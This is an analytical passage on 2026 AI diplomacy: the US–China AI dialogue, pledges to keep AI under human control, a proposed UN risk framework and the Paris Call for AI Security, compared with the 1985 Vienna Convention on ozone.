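The United States and China have at least begun talking about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they announced the dialogue after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly matching descriptions of it. The countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the November exchange, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

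Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Chinese state media reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

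Other governments have gone further in their public statements. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. That month, Secretary-General António Guterres also called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to the UN General Assembly. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked UN members to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. He wants them to agree on it by next year and back it with independent oversight.

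French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This was the closest any of these leaders came to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

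This resembles the ozone diplomacy of 1985 more than that of 1987. The Vienna Convention contained no limits, and an attempt to agree on CFC limits at the same time had failed. But the convention created a regular conference with the power to adopt protocols, and governments produced one within two and a half years. The US–China dialogue has no such power. The UN framework might eventually gain that power, but Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December.
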